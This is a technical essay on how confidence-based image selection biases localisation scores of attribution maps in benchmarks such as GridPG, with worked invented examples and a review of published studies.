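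Practitioners often divide all of a classifier's logits by a constant so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. This never changes the top prediction, but it can change which images pass a confidence cutoff. With logits of 7 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for car, the softmax probability of "dog" is 0.992. Halving the logits lowers it to 0.899, so an image that passed a cutoff of 0.99 now fails. Rescaling does not affect which images a correctness rule selects or how images rank by sigmoid probability within a class. It can change their ranking by softmax probability, because that probability depends on several rival logits at once.

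The wording of a rule may also leave unclear whether the probability is for the true class or the predicted one. Böhle and colleagues specify the true class. Rao and colleagues describe their ImageNet images as "classified with a confidence score of at least 0.99", which could mean either, although their CIFAR-10 rule requires a correct prediction. A rule that used the predicted class without checking the label would admit images that the model misclassified with high confidence.

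All the grid tests in the table measure confidence on single images. On the whole grid, softmax would prevent all the targets from passing a high cutoff. A sigmoid network has no such limit, so a tester could require every target class to still exceed, say, 0.5 on the grid. For a softmax network, a comparable condition is that the four target classes have the four highest logits. Either check would show whether the network still recognises the images after tiling, but it would also remove the grids on which the network's behaviour differs most from its behaviour on single images, so the score would cover an even narrower set of cases.

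### Four rules applied to ten images

The following table uses invented data for ten photographs in four classes. It gives softmax probabilities from one model and notes whether a second model also classifies each photograph correctly. The last four columns show which images each rule keeps. "Best per class" keeps the image with the highest confidence in each class.

| Image | True class | Top prediction | Confidence in true class | Second model right? | Correct | At least 0.99 | Best per class | Both models correct |
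|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | dog | 0.999 | yes | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| B | dog | dog | 0.996 | yes | kept | kept | – | kept |
| C | dog | dog | 0.970 | yes | kept | – | – | kept |
| D | cat | cat | 0.992 | no | kept | kept | kept | – |
| E | cat | cat | 0.640 | yes | kept | – | – | kept |
| F | cat | dog (0.991) | 0.008 | no | – | – | – | – |
| G | car | car | 0.998 | yes | kept | kept | kept | kept |
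| H | car | car | 0.420 | no | kept | – | – | – |
| I | teapot | teapot | 0.710 | yes | kept | – | kept | kept |
| J | teapot | car (0.550) | 0.380 | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Images kept | | | | | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Only A and G pass all four rules. The cutoff and the best-per-class rule each keep four images, but the cutoff keeps a second dog and no teapot, while the best-per-class rule keeps a teapot with a confidence of only 0.71. A 2×2 GridPG grid needs four different classes, so the best-per-class rule yields one grid and the cutoff yields none.

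A selection rule based on the predicted class can keep misclassified images. A cutoff of 0.99 on the top prediction, without a check of the label, would keep image F along with A, B, D and G, even though F shows a cat that the model classifies as a dog.

### Setting the number

A softmax cutoff of 0.95 guarantees that the target's logit leads every other logit by at least 2.9. The guaranteed lead is 4.6 at a cutoff of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. It rises smoothly, so it gives no reason to treat 0.99 as the point at which an image becomes recognisable.

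The number of available images limits how strict the cutoff can be. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Rao and colleagues needed 20,250 images to fill the 3×3 grids for DiFull and DiPart, but the validation set had only 10,000. They therefore reused images across grids, in cells whose maps they did not score. A stricter cutoff forces more reuse, which makes the results depend more on a small number of images. On a dataset with many classes, it can also leave the hardest classes with no images. Before choosing a cutoff, a tester should therefore count the images that pass in each class, which requires only the classifier's outputs.

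It is also best to fix the cutoff before computing any localisation scores, because a tester could otherwise try several values and keep the one that makes a favoured method look best. If the aim is only to remove images that the classifier fails to recognise, a correctness rule removes most of them and has no cutoff to tune. A high cutoff is easier to defend when the claim is about confident predictions, for instance because a system passes its less certain cases to a person.

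## How the cutoff changes the average score

The change in the average score depends on the fraction of images the cutoff removes and how much their scores differ from those of the remaining images. A tester who has scored the whole pool can compute both, but explaining why the scores differ is harder. Images classified with high confidence may, for example, show larger objects or contain clearer evidence of the class.

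### The selection effect as a covariance

Take a test on single images. Let $L_i$ be the localisation score of image $i$, and let $K_i$ be 1 if the selection rule keeps the image and 0 if it doesn't. A bar marks a mean over the whole pool, so $\bar{L}$ is the unfiltered score and $\bar{K}$ is the kept share. Discarded images add nothing to the sum of $L_i K_i$, so the filtered score is $\overline{LK}/\bar{K}$. The covariance of $L$ and $K$ is $\overline{LK} - \bar{L}\,\bar{K}$, and dividing it by the kept share gives the selection effect:

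$$\text{filtered} - \text{unfiltered} = \frac{\overline{LK}}{\bar{K}} - \bar{L} = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, K)}{\bar{K}}$$

This is exact for any pool and any rule, provided the covariance uses the number of images as its divisor. (Many statistics packages subtract one from that number by default.) An equivalent form is often easier to picture:

$$\text{filtered} - \text{unfiltered} = (1 - \bar{K}) \times (\text{mean of kept images} - \text{mean of discarded images})$$

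For the earlier example, with a kept share of 0.6 and means of 0.80 and 0.50, this gives 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12.

Filtering by confidence raises the average localisation score if images classified with high confidence tend to score higher than the rest, and lowers it if they tend to score lower. If the score is uncorrelated with selection, the average stays the same. A cutoff that discards only a small share of the images can't change the average much unless those images score very differently from the rest.

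The spread of the scores also limits the effect. Write $r$ for the correlation between $L$ and $K$, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation of $K$ is $\sqrt{\bar{K}(1-\bar{K})}$, so

$$\text{filtered} - \text{unfiltered} = r\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{K}}{\bar{K}}}$$

If localisation scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the unfiltered pool and the cutoff keeps 35% of the images, for example, the cutoff can change the average score by at most about 0.07. Rao and colleagues observed that attribution methods usually performed consistently over a wide range of inputs and deviated mainly in the best and worst cases. That would suggest a small standard deviation, but all their images had already passed a confidence cutoff of 0.99, so scores could vary much more across an unfiltered pool.

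GridPG needs another term, because an image's score there also depends on its neighbours. Let $L_i$ be the average score of image $i$ in grids whose other cells come from the whole pool, and $L_i'$ its average in grids whose other cells have also passed the filter. Then

$$\text{filtered} - \text{unfiltered} = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, K)}{\bar{K}} + \text{mean of } (L_i' - L_i) \text{ over the kept images}$$

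The neighbour term could be positive or negative. Confident neighbours may contain less evidence for the target class, which would raise the score. They may also have stronger features in general, including some that support the target class, which would lower it. Scoring the same confident targets in both kinds of grid would measure this term separately.

### A pool of 1,000 images

The following invented pool contains 1,000 images, each tested on its own. Images with higher confidence also have higher localisation scores.

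| Confidence | Images | Mean localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 200 | 0.65 |
| At least 0.99 | 350 | 0.75 |

The scores add up to 610, so the unfiltered score is 0.61. The next table applies three cutoffs to the same maps.

| Cutoff | Kept share | Filtered score | Covariance | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
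| 0.5 | 80% | 0.66 | 0.042 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.057 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 35% | 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.14 |

The last row can be checked by computing the covariance of $L_i$ and $K_i$. The mean of $L_i K_i$ is 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.2625, and the unfiltered score times the kept share is 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.2135. The covariance is the difference, 0.049, and dividing it by the kept share gives 0.049/0.35 = 0.14.

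Raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the covariance, but the selection effect still grows because the share of images kept falls faster. A larger pool would make the average more precise but would not reduce the effect. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the filtered score would still exceed the unfiltered score by 0.14.

The score rises at every step here because each step removes images with a lower average score than those that remain. A stricter cutoff does not always raise the score. If the 350 most confident images averaged 0.60 instead of 0.75, the score would be 0.56 with no filter, 0.60 at a cutoff of 0.5, 0.62 at 0.9 and 0.60 at 0.99. Explanations would still localise better on confident images than on the rest, on average, but raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower the score.

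### Differences in the pictures themselves

Part of a selection effect may come from the content of the kept images rather than from how the classifier processes them. Object size is the clearest case for box-based scores, because a uniform map, which contains no information, scores the fraction of the image that the box covers. Suppose boxes cover 40% of the image in the kept half of a pool and 20% in the discarded half. A uniform map then scores 0.30 on the whole pool and 0.40 on the kept images, a selection effect of 0.10.

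In the pointing game, a random top pixel's score rises in the same way, but GridPG does not have this problem because all its cells have the same area.

There is some evidence that images classified with high confidence have larger objects. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three reference images of the same class. The reference images were the ones ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest probability, so a ranking by confidence would also select them. From a list of sixteen kinds of difference, the annotators marked the object as smaller in 2,866 images and as larger in only 390.

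When the annotators noticed a difference in object size, the images the classifier was more confident about usually had the larger object. But they noticed a difference in fewer than 7% of the images, so the effect on the average score could be modest. If the smaller objects filled 10% of the frame and all the others filled 40%, removing every image with a smaller object would raise the average score of a uniform map by less than 0.02. Annotators may have overlooked less obvious differences in size, which would increase the effect.

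The relation between object size and classification errors is less clear. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 209 models on each kind of image. The models tended to do well on images marked as having a larger object, but the paper lists smaller objects as neither a strength nor a weakness.

The models made more errors when another prominent object was present. For ResNet-50, images with this as their main difference were about twice as common among the errors as in the whole set. With an overall accuracy of 76%, the network would classify only about half of these images correctly, so even a rule that keeps only correctly classified images would remove a disproportionate number of them. However, this estimate seems to rest on only 41 images, because the analysis assigns each image a single main difference. The annotators noted another object in 1,837 images.

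Removing crowded pictures would probably raise a pointing game score, as the lower score of Zhang and colleagues on their difficult subset suggests.

Strictly ranking images by one network's confidence seems to select images that are easy for networks in general. On the reference images, 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 99.4%. However, the annotations describe how an image differs from confidently classified ones, so some association between these differences and errors is to be expected.

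Discarded images might also score badly because their labels are wrong. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels were less accurate on the kinds of image that were difficult for the models. If a picture labelled "cat" contains no cat, no map can localise one. Filtering out this picture raises the average score by removing an invalid test case, so a selection effect is not always a distortion.

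The cutoff can also change the average by changing the class mix. If hard classes localise worse and lose more images to the cutoff, the filtered score rises even when confidence and localisation are unrelated within each class. A change in class mix can also change the mix of object sizes. ImageNet-X annotators, for example, used the label "smaller" less often for dogs than for other objects.

A tester who knows the object sizes or classes can work out how much of the change in the average score comes from a different mix of them. In the following invented example, a cutoff keeps 400 of 1,000 images.

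| Object size | Images | Kept | Mean of kept | Mean of discarded | Mean of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Small | 500 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The unfiltered score is 0.595 and the filtered score is 0.6875, so the selection effect is 0.0925. Large objects make up half of the pool but three quarters of the kept images. If the kept images had matched the pool average for their object size, the filtered score would have been 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.6625. The change in object size therefore accounts for 0.0675 of the effect. The remaining 0.025 arises because kept images score better than discarded ones with objects of the same size. That difference could reflect clutter or something else unrecorded, so it doesn't by itself show that the classifier's evidence was better.

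### Stronger or more concentrated evidence

Two pictures of dogs can give the classifier different evidence even when the dogs are equally large and the backgrounds equally plain. The GridPG score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the target's cell. If the dog's cell holds 8 units and the other cells hold 8 between them, the score is 0.50. If a clearer photograph of the dog raises its cell to 24 and the other cells stay the same, the score rises to 0.75. The clearer photograph would usually have higher confidence as well, so filtering by confidence would raise the average score.

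On a single image with a box, the score depends on where the evidence falls. A map with 10 units on the object and 10 outside it scores 0.50, while a map with 16 on the object and 4 outside scores 0.80. Both maps total 20 units, so for a method whose values add up to the logit, the score could change while the logit stays the same.

Confidence can also change without affecting the map. In the earlier example, logits of 7 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for car gave "dog" a probability of 0.992. If a second image has a cat logit of 6 and the same dog and car logits, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.731, but the map for "dog" may be identical. A cutoff of 0.99 would keep only the first image, although both could have the same localisation score. The more often confidence varies because of rival classes, the weaker its relation to localisation will be.

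Extra evidence can lower one localisation score while raising another. For example, the map for a photograph of a gondola might put 10 units of positive attribution on the boat and 2 elsewhere. A second photograph also shows the canal, which adds 4 units outside the boat and makes the classifier more confident. The share inside the boat's box falls from 10/12 = 0.83 to 10/16 = 0.63. In a grid whose other cells hold 8 units, the GridPG score rises from 12/20 = 0.60 to 16/24 = 0.67, because the canal is in the correct cell. If many confident images were like this, the same cutoff would lower the box-based average and raise the GridPG average. Finding out which pattern is more common requires measured correlations, which the next section covers.

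### Maps that explain the probability

Some attribution maps explain the softmax probability rather than the logit. Grad-CAM's original description uses logits, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that use probabilities. A high cutoff creates an additional problem for these maps because the gradient of a softmax probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

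The logarithm of softmax gives a short derivation. Let $x$ be a pixel value or an activation inside the network. Since $\ln p_c = z_c - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$,

$$\frac{1}{p_c}\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

The sum includes the target class $c$ itself. Taking that term out leaves $(1-p_c)$ times the target's gradient, minus the sum over the rival classes. Now let $q_k = p_k/(1-p_c)$ be the share of the remaining probability that belongs to rival $k$, so that these shares sum to 1. Multiplying by $p_c$ gives

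$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{k \neq c} q_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right]$$

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. It also shrinks as the confidence approaches zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* derives the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM maps whose negative values have not yet been set to zero. In this formula, the probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the logit map for the target class and the logit map for each other class.

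A localisation score that divides by the total positive attribution cancels the factor, which is the same for every pixel of one image, but not the expression in brackets. Suppose the target's gradient is 6 on the object and 4 on the background, and the rivals' weighted average is 1 on the object and 3 on the background. The logit map scores 6/10 = 0.60. Subtracting the rivals' average leaves 5 on the object and 1 on the background, so the probability map scores 5/6 = 0.83. The probability map's values are about nine times smaller at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.9, but its score is 0.83 at both if the expression in brackets stays the same.

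Subtracting the contributions to rival classes can improve localisation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows a picture of a cat and a boxer dog in which the logit version of Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" wrongly marks the boxer, whereas the probability version does not. Subtraction also corrects the earlier two-cell grid, where cell A contributed 6 units to the logit for class $b$ and cell B contributed 9. The contributions to class $a$ were the reverse, so subtracting them leaves −3 in cell A and +3 in cell B, and the score for $b$ rises from 0.60 to 1.00. Adding a constant to all the logits no longer affects the result, because the constant cancels.

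In practice, the common factor does not always cancel. Code often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the positive attributions total $10^{-9}$ and the constant is $10^{-8}$, a true score of 0.80 becomes 0.07. Rounding can do more damage, because 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 as exactly 1, which makes $1 - p_c$ zero. The target's own gradient then disappears from the calculation, even if tiny terms for the rivals remain.

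*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes such an extreme case, an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The probability version of Grad-CAM failed to mark the animal, but the logit version marked it correctly. A confidence cutoff would keep this image. If enough of the kept images were like it, filtering would lower the average score of probability maps and might raise that of logit maps.

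The problem mainly affects tests on single images. In GridPG, an image with a confidence of 0.999 on its own may have a confidence of only 0.25 in a 2×2 grid, where the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.19, too large to cause the problem.

Using the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $p_c$ but not $1 - p_c$, so the gradient still vanishes as confidence approaches 1. When Lerma and Lucas tried this in preliminary tests, the maps mostly looked the same as those for the plain probability. For ordinary Grad-CAM, this is because the two gradients differ only by a common factor, which disappears when the map is normalised. In their illustrated example, the maps differed visibly for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of inputs between a baseline and the real image. Confidence changes along that series, so the factor differs between the gradients. Such methods are also less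 affected by vanishing gradients, because confidence is lower at some of the intermediate inputs.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability instead. The resulting map is the logit map plus $(1 - p_c)$ times the difference between the target's map and the weighted average of its rivals' maps. This avoids the vanishing gradient, but a strict cutoff is poorly suited to testing the proposal on single images. The added difference has a weight of 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but less than 0.01 at confidences above 0.99, so the cutoff would keep mainly images on which the new map is almost the same as the logit map.

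The choice of which output to explain can change localisation scores even without a confidence filter. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to respond to a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels should matter. They measured how much of the pattern lay among each map's highest-ranked pixels. For methods that use input gradients, including those that combine gradients over a series of inputs, explaining logits located the pattern better than explaining probabilities.

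Scaling every pixel by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, so for methods that use a single gradient, subtracting rival classes is a more likely cause than the shrinkage. Yang and colleagues also found that the difference between explaining logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes increased. They attribute this to softmax, but their three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the only reason.

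### Selecting on a noisy measure

Selection can also mislead when the measure used to select images varies partly by chance. A dispute about new test images for ImageNet illustrates this, although it concerned classification accuracy rather than localisation.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs and asked crowd workers which of them showed the labelled class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers built three test sets from one pool of candidates, each with ten images per class, and removed incorrect images by hand. They then compared the average accuracy of many models on each new set with the average on the original validation set.

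| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The models were the same each time, so the choice of images alone moved the average by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet and similar early designs. They suggest that some images may have been harder because of object size, unusual poses or photographic filters, but they did not test these possibilities. The order of the models barely changed between the original set and the matched set, so a large shift in the average does not necessarily reverse a comparison between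 models.

The drop of 11.8 points was puzzling because the new images were supposed to match the originals. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models failed to generalise to slightly harder images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching process. Each selection frequency came from only about ten workers, so it could be too high or too low by chance. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check, while the candidates came straight from a photo-sharing site and were probably worse on average. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a candidate than for an original image.

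They illustrate this with two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. After ten flips of every coin, about one fair coin in 1,024 will have landed heads every time. Its record matches those of the rigged coins, but it will average five heads over the next ten flips.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies by showing each image to 40 new workers. In the original measurements, the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones, 73% against 71%. In the repeat measurements, their average was lower, 80.7% against 85.2%. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

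They also show that the bias depends on the number of workers per image. In a simplified model with ten workers per image and one plausible spread of image quality, about 29% of the matched set still has the selection frequencies of the unselected candidates. Collecting more images doesn't change that share, but asking more workers about each image reduces it. When they repeated the matching on the original data with five workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

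A fixed classifier normally gives the same image the same confidence every time, so a claim about images that this classifier recognises with at least 0.99 confidence contains no hidden error from random variation. Such variation matters when a tester takes confidence as a sign of something broader, such as how recognisable an image is to networks of the same design. Retraining the network from a different random start, or cropping the picture slightly differently, would change the confidence somewhat. Some images therefore pass the cutoff partly by luck, and their average confidence would probably be lower after retraining or recropping.

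The same luck could affect the localisation score. If chance variation in training raised the dog logit for one photograph, it may also have added positive attribution to the dog. The filtered score would then be slightly higher than the score for the same photographs with a retrained network. As with the ImageNet workers, using more photographs would not remove this bias, but averaging each image's confidence over several training runs before applying the cutoff would reduce it.

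## What studies have measured about confidence and localisation

Four studies offer evidence on whether attribution maps localise better on images that the classifier classifies with more confidence. Only one, on chest X-rays, reports a correlation between confidence and localisation, and none recomputes a localisation score at several confidence cutoffs. All four appeared before 2025 and tested convolutional networks.

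### A correlation on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2022. The figures here are from the July 2022 preprint, and some differ in the journal version.

Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. For each finding, the researchers turned the attribution map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then computed its IoU with the radiologists' outline. They also ran the pointing game, which they call the hit rate. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays, which showed how closely radiologists agree.

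Grad-CAM generally localised best of the seven methods, and its localisation was positively correlated with the classifier's confidence across images. This suggests that selecting images by high confidence would raise the average localisation score, though not necessarily at every cutoff.

How well the correlation reflects the quality of the maps depends on which X-rays are included. Saporta and colleagues drew a map's outline only for findings that the classifier predicted. If the classifier misses a finding, there is no outline to compare with the radiologists', so the IoU is zero. Suppose a disease is present in 100 X-rays, and the classifier detects it in 70, with an IoU of 0.30 every time, and misses it in 30. Confidence is unrelated to IoU among the 70, but the correlation across all 100 is strongly positive because the misses have both low confidence and an IoU of zero. False alarms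 lower the correlation because they combine high confidence with an IoU of zero.

For this reason, Saporta and colleagues report their main localisation scores on true positives only, meaning X-rays where the finding is present and the classifier predicted it. They did not want to penalise the attribution method for the classifier's errors, and the radiologists in the comparison had been told which findings were present. They also report the mean IoU on the full dataset, so their paper comes closest to a published comparison of filtered and unfiltered scores. But the full-dataset score, like Top-1 Loc, counts missed findings as failures. In the example above, it would be 0.21, against 0.30 on the true positives, and the difference would not show what a map for a missed finding looks like.

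The size and shape of the findings may also explain part of the correlation. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. Small findings probably also receive lower confidence, in which case confidence and IoU would rise together even if confidence itself had no effect on IoU. This would affect GridPG less because it scores whole cells.

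Good classification of individual findings doesn't ensure good localisation. The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's mean IoU for these devices was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357, among the worst of the ten findings. Even on true positives, Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the radiologists'. For lung lesions, it was 65.9% worse.

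The correlation may not carry over to ImageNet. CheXpert classifiers give each finding its own probability, and several can be high at once. On ImageNet, softmax confidence also depends on the rival classes, so its relation to localisation could be weaker. The relation may also vary between hospitals, since Chapagai and colleagues found a reversal for one of their two classifiers.

### Photographs grouped by confidence

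In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) grouped photographs by confidence, but they measured how well people judged the classifier's predictions rather than how well the maps localised. Participants saw a photograph and a ResNet-34's top prediction with its probability, and most also saw an explanation, such as a Grad-CAM map. They then decided whether the prediction was right. The main study had 320 participants without special training, split between ImageNet and a collection of dog breeds.

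The three groups are called Easy, Medium and Hard, but they are not simply high, middling and low confidence. Easy images are those the classifier got right with a probability of at least 0.8 or wrong with one below 0.3. Hard images are the reverse, and Medium images have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Each group contained 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions. To see the effect of confidence, a reader has to look at correct and wrong predictions separately, as in these results for ImageNet:

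| Shown with the prediction | Correct, at least 0.8 | Correct, 0.4 to 0.6 | Correct, below 0.3 | Wrong, below 0.3 | Wrong, 0.4 to 0.6 | Wrong, at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 92.2% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Probability and Grad-CAM | 98.0% | 90.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 60.4% | 40.2% |
| Probability and Extremal Perturbation | 97.1% | 84.1% | 78.6% | 86.4% | 58.2% | 37.4% |

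The percentages are the share of participants' decisions that were right. (Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible.)

With Grad-CAM, participants accepted 98.0% of the confident correct predictions but only 78.8% of those with confidence below 0.3. Participants who saw no map showed nearly the same drop, from 92.2% to 75.5%, so the drop with Grad-CAM doesn't show that the maps got worse. All participants could see the probability, and a person told that the classifier is 20% sure has a reason to reject its answer whatever the map looks like. The low-confidence photographs were probably also harder for people, since Nguyen and colleagues found that Hard images often show partly hidden objects or could reasonably belong to several classes.

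The differences between rows are also uncertain, because each percentage is based on roughly 100 decisions. A figure near 79% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Nguyen and colleagues computed localisation scores on the 150 correctly classified images in each dataset to test whether the maps that localise well are the ones that help people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with participants' accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the standard box test with an IoU above 0.5. In every other case, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Confidence could explain part of even the small positive correlations. Participants did worse on correct predictions with low confidence, so if IoU was also lower on those images, IoU and accuracy would be correlated without the maps helping anyone.

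Those 150 images fall into three confidence bands of 50, and the code and data are public, so someone could compare the bands' localisation scores. The test would be weak, since the mean IoU of two bands would need to differ by about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance, assuming a standard deviation of 0.2.

The published study shows a difference in human accuracy between confidence groups. It does not show a correlation between confidence and localisation, or an effect of a confidence cutoff on localisation scores. The study also tests 19 confidence thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, to measure how often a simple rule would be right if it accepted every prediction above the threshold and rejected the rest. This test does not use explanation maps, so it does not measure how a cutoff affects localisation.

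### Easy and hard pairs of classes

Fresz and colleagues varied how similar the classes were, but did not filter their images. Their grids, which they call mosaics, differ from GridPG's in that two of the four images show the target class and two show other classes. Their main score, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target images, so an even spread scores 0.5. They built 200 mosaics from an easy pair of classes, tabby cat and sports car, and 200 from a hard pair, Bernese mountain dog and Greater Swiss mountain dog. Another 10,000 mosaics covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

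Precision was clearly lower for the mountain dogs than for the cats and cars, with ImageNet in between. Fresz and colleagues also checked whether the attribution methods rank similarly from one mosaic to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every mosaic and about 0 if the rankings are random. The table gives alpha for eight methods and shows how often the ordinary ResNet-50's top prediction was one of the classes in the mosaic.

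| Mosaics | Alpha, ResNet-50 | Alpha, VGG-11 | Top prediction is in the mosaic, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat and sports car | 0.88 | 0.56 | 45% |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Two mountain dog breeds | 0.25 | 0.14 | 91% |

The low agreement on the mountain dogs is unsurprising, because when every method localises poorly, the differences between them are small and chance can easily change their ranking.

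The last column suggests that maps don't localise better when the classifier is more certain. Precision was highest on the cat and car mosaics, where ResNet-50's top prediction was neither a tabby cat nor a sports car more than half the time. It was lowest on the dog mosaics, where the top prediction was almost always one of the two breeds. Fresz and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher on the dog mosaics because all four dogs contribute to the same classes. This overlap would also explain the low precision, since each breed's features count as evidence for the other.

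Fresz and colleagues found a difference between classes, and similarity between the classes explains it better than confidence does. They did not record the classifier's confidence on individual images. A confidence cutoff might have removed some of the dog images, but the dogs in the remaining images would still share features with the other breed.

Another of their results is more informative about confidence, though only indirectly. They checked whether mosaics that are hard for one attribution method are also hard for the others. On the dog mosaics, the precision scores of some methods were highly correlated, and those of Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ were almost perfectly correlated. On the cat and car mosaics, most correlations were close to 0 and the highest was 0.54.

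If confidence strongly affected the localisation of every method, all of them should tend to score well on the confident images and badly on the others, so their scores would rise and fall together. The cat and car mosaics show little sign of this. This evidence isn't decisive, because the classifier's confidence may have varied too little across most of those images to reveal an effect. But it makes it unlikely that one confidence cutoff would shift every method's score by the same amount.

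### The spread among images above 0.99

Rao and colleagues' AggAtt (aggregate attributions) can be used to check whether high confidence is enough for good localisation. If it were, images that had all passed a strict confidence cutoff would have uniformly high localisation scores. Rao and colleagues take all the attribution maps for the target in the top-left cell of the grid, sort them from the best localisation score to the worst, divide them into six bins, and average the maps in each bin pixel by pixel. The outer bins are narrow so that rare failures remain visible, with the last bin holding the worst 2% of maps and the one before it the next 3%.

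The classifier's confidence was at least 0.99 for every image in these grids, but all four methods that Rao and colleagues examined in this way on ordinary GridPG localised poorly in the last two bins, including layer-wise relevance propagation, the best-performing method overall.

Features of the target class in neighbouring cells explain some of these failures, but not all the weak maps in the study. AggAtt also covers the DiFull setting, where no other cell can influence the output, and RISE still localised well on only about half of the images there. RISE covers the picture with random masks and records how the output changes, so a pixel in another cell gets credit whenever the same masks happen to leave both it and the target visible. This noise comes from the attribution method, so it would remain however confident the classifier was.

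Some of the variation in localisation scores comes from the grids rather than from any one method. On a VGG-19 network, Rao and colleagues compared the scores of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with those of Integrated Gradients at the input, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.3, and it rose to 0.78 after they blurred the Integrated Gradients maps to remove noise. After blurring, the same grids therefore tended to score low under two quite different methods, even though every image in them had passed the confidence cutoff.

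Differences in confidence could still explain some of the spread in scores. When the top class's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the minimum lead of its logit over every other logit doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Rao and colleagues did not report whether images in the worst bins had lower confidence than those in the best. AggAtt shows the spread of scores within one filtered set, but it can't show how the filter changed the average because there are no images below 0.99 for comparison.

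### The missing cutoff sweep

There appears to be no published study that recomputes GridPG scores at several confidence cutoffs. The experiment would not be difficult, and for most attribution methods it would cost little more than an ordinary GridPG test:

1. Draw 2,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set, without any filter. Record each image's confidence and whether the classifier's top prediction is correct.
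2. Place each image in a 2×2 grid with three random images of other classes from the whole validation set. Compute the map for the image's true class and its localisation score.
3. Average the scores of the images above each cutoff, for example 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The same maps serve for every cutoff.
4. For each cutoff, place the images that pass it in new grids whose other three images also pass, and score them again.

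Step 3 measures how the average changes when only the targets are filtered, and step 4 adds the effect of filtering their neighbours. Running an ordinary GridPG test at two cutoffs would give only the total of the two effects.

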